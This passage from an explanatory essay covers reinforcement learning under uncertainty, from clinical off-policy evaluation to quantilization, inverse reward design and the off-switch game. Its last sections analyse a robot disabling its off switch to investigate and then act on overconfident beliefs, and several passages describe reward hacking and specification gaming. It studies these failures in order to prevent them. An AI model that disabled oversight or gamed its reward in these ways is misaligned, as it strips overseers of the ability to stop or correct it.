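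*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites two recent papers on timing. *Off by a beat*, by Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, examines how misaligned times affect learned sepsis treatment. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), by Frost, Vaidya and Harris, examines the related practice of forcing irregular decision times into a fixed schedule. They used a simple grid world and a diabetes simulator so that they could run the learned policies and observe the results. The policies performed significantly worse after this resampling, and standard off-policy evaluation could miss the decline. A later account of the simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, adds that the decline is undetectable when the test data have been resampled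 in a similar way.

Shorter periods make such mistakes less likely. Sun and Tang (2026) compared periods of one, two, four and eight hours in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, and the one- and two-hour versions did best overall. However, dividing a stay into 52 one-hour periods instead of 13 four-hour ones gives a doctor many more chances to depart from the policy, which makes importance weighting even less reliable.

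### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

Rhee instead looked for confounding in the reward. The study covers 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals with strokes caused by blocked arteries. The policies chose among six drug treatments to prevent further clots, first soon after the stroke and again at discharge. The main outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

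Rhee trained five families of algorithm, and none showed an improvement over doctors on a common reward. Rhee then tested different rewards with CQL alone, as part of a larger set of 14 designs. Fitted Q-evaluation gave these estimates of the gain over doctors:

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
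| Disability compared with prediction | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability and worsening compared with predictions | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

The gain in the second row (p = 0.0002) was no longer distinguishable from zero once Rhee accounted for each patient's expected outcome. Disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, so Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment. Rhee then subtracted the predictions from both parts of the reward, so that the policy was rewarded only for doing better than predicted. Suppose one patient has a predicted score of 4 and ends up at 3, while another has a predicted score of 1 and ends up at 1. The ordinary reward is higher for the second patient, but only the first did better than expected. For disability after one year, in 35,744 patients, the gain also disappeared,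 falling from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

In theory, subtracting such a prediction shouldn't change the difference between policies, because the prediction depends only on the patient's condition before treatment and so shifts every policy's true value by the same amount. The drop suggests that the original evaluation counted differences in severity as effects of treatment, though noise may also have contributed. When Rhee subtracted only the prediction of disability and kept the ordinary penalty for early worsening, the estimate fell to −0.0065, a drop larger than the original gain.

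A common check for confounding had missed the problem. The *E-value* measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For the gain of +0.0101 it was 18.37, which seems very reassuring. Rhee argues that the check failed because it tests for unrecorded factors, but the problem came from recorded severity that was built into the reward. Another, simpler reason may be that Rhee calculated the E-value from the gain divided by its standard error, so a tiny but precisely estimated gain could get a high E-value.

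Even before the correction, the gain was only about 6 percent of the smallest change in disability that matters to patients. Subtracting the predictions may have removed up to 27 percent of a real benefit, by Rhee's estimate, but restoring that share would still leave a very small gain. Importance weighting was inconclusive because its effective sample size was only 0.21 percent of the number of patients.

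Learned policies could still improve stroke care despite these results. Doctors in these hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, and the study did not cover decisions such as when to dissolve or remove a clot. The correction accounts only for severity that appears in the records, so it can't remove the effect of anything doctors saw but did not write down.

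### Evidence from vasopressin and diabetes

The case for learning from records is stronger when the question is narrow. The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock study (OVISS), published in *JAMA* in 2025, used reinforcement learning to study when doctors should add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. According to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, starting vasopressin earlier, when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine and had less organ failure, reduced the odds of dying in hospital by 19 percent compared with usual care. If 40 percent of patients would otherwise die, this would lower the death rate to about 35 percent.

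A rule about one drug is easier to evaluate than a policy that chooses among 25 options every four hours, because more patients are likely to have received the recommended treatment. The finding agrees with current guidelines. But Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted by CHEST Physician, cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The study also can't rule out confounding, since doctors who start vasopressin early may differ in other ways, such as how closely they watch their patients.

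A randomized trial could settle whether earlier vasopressin saves lives, because it would assign the treatment at random. The trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 percent. Testing whether the program beats doctors would take a different trial that randomized use of the program.

*Insulin4RL* (2026), which deals with insulin in intensive care, cites a 2023 proof-of-concept trial in *Nature Medicine* that tested a learned policy on patients with type 2 diabetes. A trial like this measures what happens under the policy directly, so it needs no importance weights or guesses about treatments that nobody gave. It can show that using the policy is feasible and how patients' blood sugar changes, but without a comparison group it can't show that they did better than they would have with ordinary care. Diabetes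 is also an easier case than sepsis, because blood sugar readings give frequent feedback, while sepsis researchers often have only one outcome at the end of a long series of decisions.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the more immediate and irreversible a program's actions are, the stronger the evidence for it should be. An estimate from records may be enough to choose which treatment to test next, but a program that controls a drug pump needs much stronger evidence. Gottesman and colleagues likewise expect records to be most reliable for refining what doctors already do, rather than for discovering new treatments.

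## How should an agent act on an estimate that may be wrong?

The simplest approach is to choose the option with the highest estimate, as if the estimates were exact. This works for a single choice if the agent cares only about the expected return, can learn nothing more before choosing, and has estimates that are sound averages, already shrunk towards a prior. The agent should then treat a plan that is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 the same as one that is certainly worth 1. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends this to uncertainty about the reward. An agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves the same if we replace the possible rewards with their average.

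Choosing the option with the highest estimated value can fail when the agent can learn from its choices. Suppose a safe option pays 1 each round, and a new option either always pays 2 or always pays nothing. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the new option paying 2, so it estimates that option's value at 0.8 per round. If it always chooses the option with the higher estimate, it takes the safe one every time and earns 10 over ten rounds. If it tries the new option once and then keeps the better one, it earns 20 with probability 0.4 and 9 with probability 0.6, which averages 13.4.

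The trial is worth 3.4 because its result can change the other nine choices. If n rounds remain, trying the new option is better on average than not trying it when the probability that it is good exceeds 1/(n + 1). That threshold is one half in the last round and one eleventh when ten rounds remain.

### Uncertainty about a value is not the spread of returns

The agent can't tell from the estimate of 0.8 alone whether a trial is worthwhile. Suppose a third option pays 2 with probability 0.4, independently each round, and the agent knows this. This option's estimate is also 0.8, and its next reward has the same probabilities as the new option's. But the agent learns nothing from one trial, so trying it once and going back to the safe option earns only 9.8.

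Distributional critics predict the whole range of possible returns instead of the average. Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, point out that this range reflects chance in the environment and the policy, not epistemic uncertainty about the average. An agent that mistook the range for epistemic uncertainty would keep choosing the third option to learn more about it.

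### How agents represent their uncertainty

A common method is to train an *ensemble* of several critics, each with a different random starting point or a different sample of the data, and measure how much their estimates differ. The estimates should be close where the data determine the value and differ elsewhere.

When an agent bootstraps, its value estimate for a state can be inaccurate however often it has visited that state. Suppose it has moved from state A to state B thousands of times but has seen only ten outcomes at B, six of them rewarded. Its estimate for B has a typical error of about 0.15. The estimate for A depends on B's, so with a discount of 0.9 its typical error is about 0.14. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) therefore requires a measure of uncertainty to reflect both how uncertain the critic's training targets are and whether it has trained on the state at all.

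*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) proposed passing uncertainty back from state to state, as the Bellman equation does with values. In simplified form,

U(s) = w(s) + γ² E( U(s′) ),

where U(s) is the variance of the agent's belief about the value of s, and w(s) is the part due to limited data about s itself. The discount is squared because variances are in squared units. The 2017 version gives an upper bound on the variance, and *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) derives a version that the variance satisfies exactly under its assumptions.

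Van der Vaart and colleagues work with whole distributions. Their *epistemic Bellman operator* turns one range of plausible values into another:

1. Draw a set of values for all states and actions from the current range.
2. Use these values to compute the usual bootstrapped targets.
3. Add random noise to represent what the data leave open at each point.
4. Treat the distribution of the results as the new range, and repeat.

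They prove that this process always settles on the same final distribution, whatever range it starts from. For a fixed policy, the average of that distribution is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation. The proof gives theoretical support to several existing algorithms, since nobody had shown that their uncertainty estimates would settle at all.

The final distribution can still be too narrow. Suppose a state always leads back to itself, the discount is 0.9, and the agent knows the reward there to within about 0.1. If the reward is 0.1 higher than the agent thinks, it is 0.1 higher on every visit, so the value is off by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. But the operator draws fresh noise on each pass, which lets errors on different visits cancel, so it gives a typical error of 0.1/√(1 − 0.81), or about 0.23. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) instead adds up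 the discounted local uncertainties along the policy's path, which gives 1 here. That sum is too cautious when the errors are independent.

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2021) measures uncertainty with a single critic, provided the agent has also learned a model of its environment. The agent can estimate a state's value directly, or use the model to look one or more steps ahead and apply the critic there. If the model and the critic are both right, all these estimates agree, so disagreement among them serves as the measure. Suppose the critic gives A a value of 0.9 and B a value of 0.6, and the model predicts that A leads to B with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, looking one step ahead gives A a value of 0.54 instead of 0.9, so at least one of the model and the critic must be wrong. As with a small Bellman error, agreement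 doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

### How well do these measures track real error?

Filos and colleagues trained an agent on varying numbers of levels from five video games and then measured the disagreement among its value estimates. The disagreement was always low on the levels the agent had trained on and higher on new ones. Training on more levels reduced the disagreement on new levels and improved the agent's scores there. This is evidence that the measure detects unfamiliar situations. It doesn't show that the size of the disagreement matches the size of the error, because the researchers compared the disagreement with game scores, not with measured errors in the value estimates.

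The measure also helped an agent explore. In one test, a simulated walking robot received no reward for any step that scored below a threshold, so it had to find good movements largely without guidance. The highest possible score was 1,000.

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 570 | 80 |
| Planning with averaged estimates | 690 | 210 |
| Planning with a bonus for disagreement | 1,000 | 330 |
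| Planning with a bonus from an ensemble of critics | 980 | 280 |

Planning alone produced some of the improvement, and the bonus for disagreement produced the rest. Each method had only three runs, so the small differences between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The evidence on ensembles is mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), an ensemble of ten small networks started out very uncertain, and its estimates narrowed around the true values as data came in, both in a choice among three options and in a difficult task with 210 states. Each network had its own fixed random function added to its output, which helps keep the networks different where data are scarce. But *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no explicit evidence that the uncertainty of such ensembles generally shrinks with more data, and no guarantee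 that it is meaningful for extreme inputs. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that critics trained on separate parts of a fixed dataset differ very little in practice. They therefore understate their uncertainty, which makes the agent more likely to choose actions the data don't cover.

Even a varied ensemble can miss errors that its members share. Critics trained on the confounded hospital records described earlier would all learn that treated patients survive less often, and their estimates would get closer together as the number of records grew.

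An uncertainty measure can still be useful. Van der Vaart and colleagues adjusted PPO's limit on policy changes to allow larger changes where the estimated advantages were more certain. When they measured uncertainty with an ensemble, learning improved greatly in several small test environments and never became much worse. A single-network approximation that needed less computation improved learning in some environments but made it significantly worse in the game Breakout.

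### Optimism, posterior sampling and pessimism

An agent that has an estimated value μ and a standard deviation σ for each option can use them in several ways. An *optimistic* agent chooses the option with the highest μ + βσ, and a *pessimistic* agent chooses the one with the highest μ − βσ, where the positive number β sets how much uncertainty counts for or against an option. *Posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible value for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw, so the probability of choosing an option equals the probability the agent assigns to it being the best.

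In the ten-round example, the new option has μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.98. With β = 1, the optimist values it at 1.78 and tries it immediately, while the pessimist values it at −0.18 and never tries it. An agent using posterior sampling has a 40 percent chance of trying it in each round until it does. The table shows the average total over ten rounds, first for an agent whose belief is right and then for agents that are wrong about the chance that the new option is good.

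| Rule | Believes 0.4, truth 0.4 | Believes 0.4, truth 0.05 | Believes 0.01, truth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 13.4 | 9.55 | 10 |
| Posterior sampling | 12.8 | 9.48 | 10.16 |
| Pessimism | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An optimistic agent loses less than half a point when its estimate is too high, because one trial corrects the error, but it loses 3.4 points when it is too certain of its estimate, because it never runs that trial. Posterior sampling recovers a little of this loss, since it occasionally tries options that are probably bad by its estimates.

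Optimism suits an agent that can test its options with little loss and survive the failures. If the new option gave a reward of −50 per round instead of 0 in the bad case, trying it once would give an average total of −16.6 over the ten rounds. An agent with β = 2 would try it anyway, because its optimistic estimate is −29.2 + 2 × 25.5, or about 21.7.

Posterior sampling suits similar settings and spreads trials over many options without the need to choose β. But it has its own maximization bias. Van der Vaart and colleagues show that if an agent draws a set of values, picks the best action in it, and uses the same draw to value that action, its average estimate will be too high. In a small test problem, this error grew in proportion to the noise, even though the agent had unbiased estimates of the rewards and transitions. Choosing the action with one draw and valuing it with another, as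 in double Q-learning, removed the error.

Pessimism suits an agent that must learn from a fixed set of records. In state Z, the recorded action is worth 1 and the critic wrongly estimates an untested action at 3. If the ensemble's standard deviation for the untested action is 2.5, subtracting one standard deviation (β = 1) lowers the estimate to 0.5, and the agent correctly chooses the recorded action. If the critics agree more closely and the standard deviation is 0.5, the estimate falls only to 2.5, so the agent chooses the untested action and gets nothing. Overstated uncertainty does less obvious harm, because the agent keeps rejecting good but rarely recorded actions, as it can with conservative Q-learning.

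Yu and colleagues state when pessimism works for choosing among a language model's answers. Each answer's score, once lowered by a penalty, should not exceed the answer's true quality, and for good answers the lowered score should be close to that quality. A larger penalty makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

Planning over many steps further limits which rules an agent can use. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that an agent can use Bellman equations to solve a problem step by step for the best case, the worst case or the average over its uncertainty, but not for other attitudes to uncertainty. An agent that applies a moderate penalty for uncertainty at every step may therefore not find the policy with the best penalized total.

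### Quantilization

An agent can also limit its optimization without measuring its uncertainty. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such method, *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The agent starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by estimated value. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks at random from the top 10 percent.

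The guarantee holds because a q-quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the damage that the estimate ignores is never negative, the expected damage is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution is people's actions, and one in 10,000 of them causes 1,000 units of damage that the estimate ignores, while the rest cause none. Imitating people then causes 0.1 units of damage on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 1. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate causes 1,000 if that action is the damaging one.

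*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked the individual apples.

The rarer the bad actions are, the smaller q can be. In the earlier case, one answer in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but gets a score of 10 from the reward model, while ordinary answers average 0. A 0.1-quantilizer would get an average quality of 1.20 and a 0.01-quantilizer 1.42, but a 0.001-quantilizer would choose only the bad answers and get −3.

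Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee holds. He splits the true value of an action into the part the agent can estimate and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k over people's actions, a q-quantilizer's expected true value is at least

average estimated part − k/q.

If the hidden part can also be a large benefit, the guarantee no longer holds. People's actions might include some with huge hidden benefits and others with huge hidden harms, which average out to zero. A quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. In that case only imitation has a guarantee, because it keeps both in their original proportions.

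Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose stated goals were easy to exploit. For example, an agent rewarded for the forward lean of a one-legged robot makes the robot fall over instead of hopping. Quantilizers did better than ordinary optimizers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for one of those two, a pinball game. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the behaviour the theory describes.

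MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten separate choices, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. The method also depends heavily on the choice of base distribution. If harmful actions that look valuable are common in that distribution, quantilization will make them more common.

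Another way to limit optimization is the softer form of best-of-n sampling mentioned earlier. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, choosing among 75 candidate movements. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. The better settings added about 8 or 9 percentage points, while very soft selection lost most of this gain. No single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, so the benefit over taking the highest score was modest.

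### When the reward itself may be wrong

Uncertainty about returns doesn't cover the possibility that the reward is wrong. The critics in an ensemble trained on the boat-racing game would all confidently predict a high score for circling. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about catastrophe for agents with fixed objectives, and suggest that an agent might instead keep learning what people want as it acts.

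*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps with dirt and grass, and never considers lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava, because nothing in the reward discourages it.

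Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well where she tested it. For each candidate for the true reward, the probability that she would have written the reward she did is proportional to

exp( β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the test maps ).

In this formula, β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with a prior over the candidates. Penalizing lava, ignoring it and rewarding it would all have produced the same behaviour on maps without lava, so the robot can't tell from her written reward which one she intended. It becomes fairly confident about dirt and grass but remains uncertain about lava.

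Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot use this uncertainty by choosing the route with the best worst case. Suppose the robot estimates that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10, and a shortcut across it saves 2. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that plans with the average takes the shortcut. In the worst case the shortcut is worth 2 − 10 = −8, so their robot goes around.

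Worst-case planning needs a point of comparison. If we define one route as worth zero under every candidate reward, the robot will take that route unless another is better under all of them. The choice of reference route therefore matters, although it would make no difference to a robot that plans with the average of the candidate rewards. In experiments, the best point of comparison was what the robot would typically have encountered on the training maps.

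The robot reliably avoided lava when it had simple indicators for each type of terrain. It also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Such a robot also avoids good surprises, like a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer compare possible rewards. The robot could then ask once about lava or gold instead of always avoiding both.

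### The off-switch game

Asking a person is useful only if the agent lets the answer change what it does. In the off-switch game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but its plan could help or harm them. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes the robot's belief as the probability p that the plan is good. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and being switched off is worth 0. At p = 0.6, acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the bad plans.

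| Probability that the plan is good | Act immediately | Wait for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot can expect to do at least as well by letting a person who always judges correctly decide whether its plan goes ahead, and better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about the plan's value, and when waiting has no downside, that information can't make the expected result worse. If the person decided at random whether to switch the robot off, the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

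For a robot whose belief about the plan's value is normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × r − |μ| × c.

Here r measures how strongly the person's willingness to let the plan proceed rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when the person is less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

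Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Does the deference last?

An agent's uncertainty protects people only if its prior allows for the mistake it is making. *Embedded Agency* notes that Bayesian learning guarantees little about choosing good actions unless the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. If a robot considers only rewards under which its plan is good, it is certain that the plan is good (p = 1) and will treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. Inverse reward design has the same weakness. If the robot describes terrain only by its colour, it may have no candidate reward close to what Alice wants.

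Another objection is that the robot may stop deferring as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person is the only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. If p is 0.6 and the person errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5. If the robot can find out the truth through an investigation that reduces the payoff by 0.5, disabling the switch is worth 5.5.

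One reply is that this does no harm if the robot does find out the truth, because the person then gets 5.5 instead of 5. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose its investigation raises p to 0.99, but only 60 percent of the plans to which it gives this probability are good. It calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 8.9, so it acts, even though acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 5. The objection is therefore strongest when the robot is overconfident, which is also when people most need the switch.

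Designers could cap the robot's confidence by reserving, say, 15 percent probability for flaws it can't identify. It would then keep waiting for anyone who errs less than 15 percent of the time. But it would also wait when it didn't need to, and the designers would have to choose the percentage without knowing how often such flaws occur.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a different reply, treating the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The agent should obey the command, neither block it nor provoke it, and otherwise do its work well. "Non-Archimedean" describes preferences in which no amount of one good can outweigh another, so no estimate of the task's value, however high, could justify disabling the off switch. An agent with these preferences would still stop on command after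 it had learned everything it could about the task. Designers would have to find a way to give an agent such preferences. Adding a finite penalty for disobedience to a learned value estimate would not be enough, because a large enough predicted reward could outweigh the penalty.
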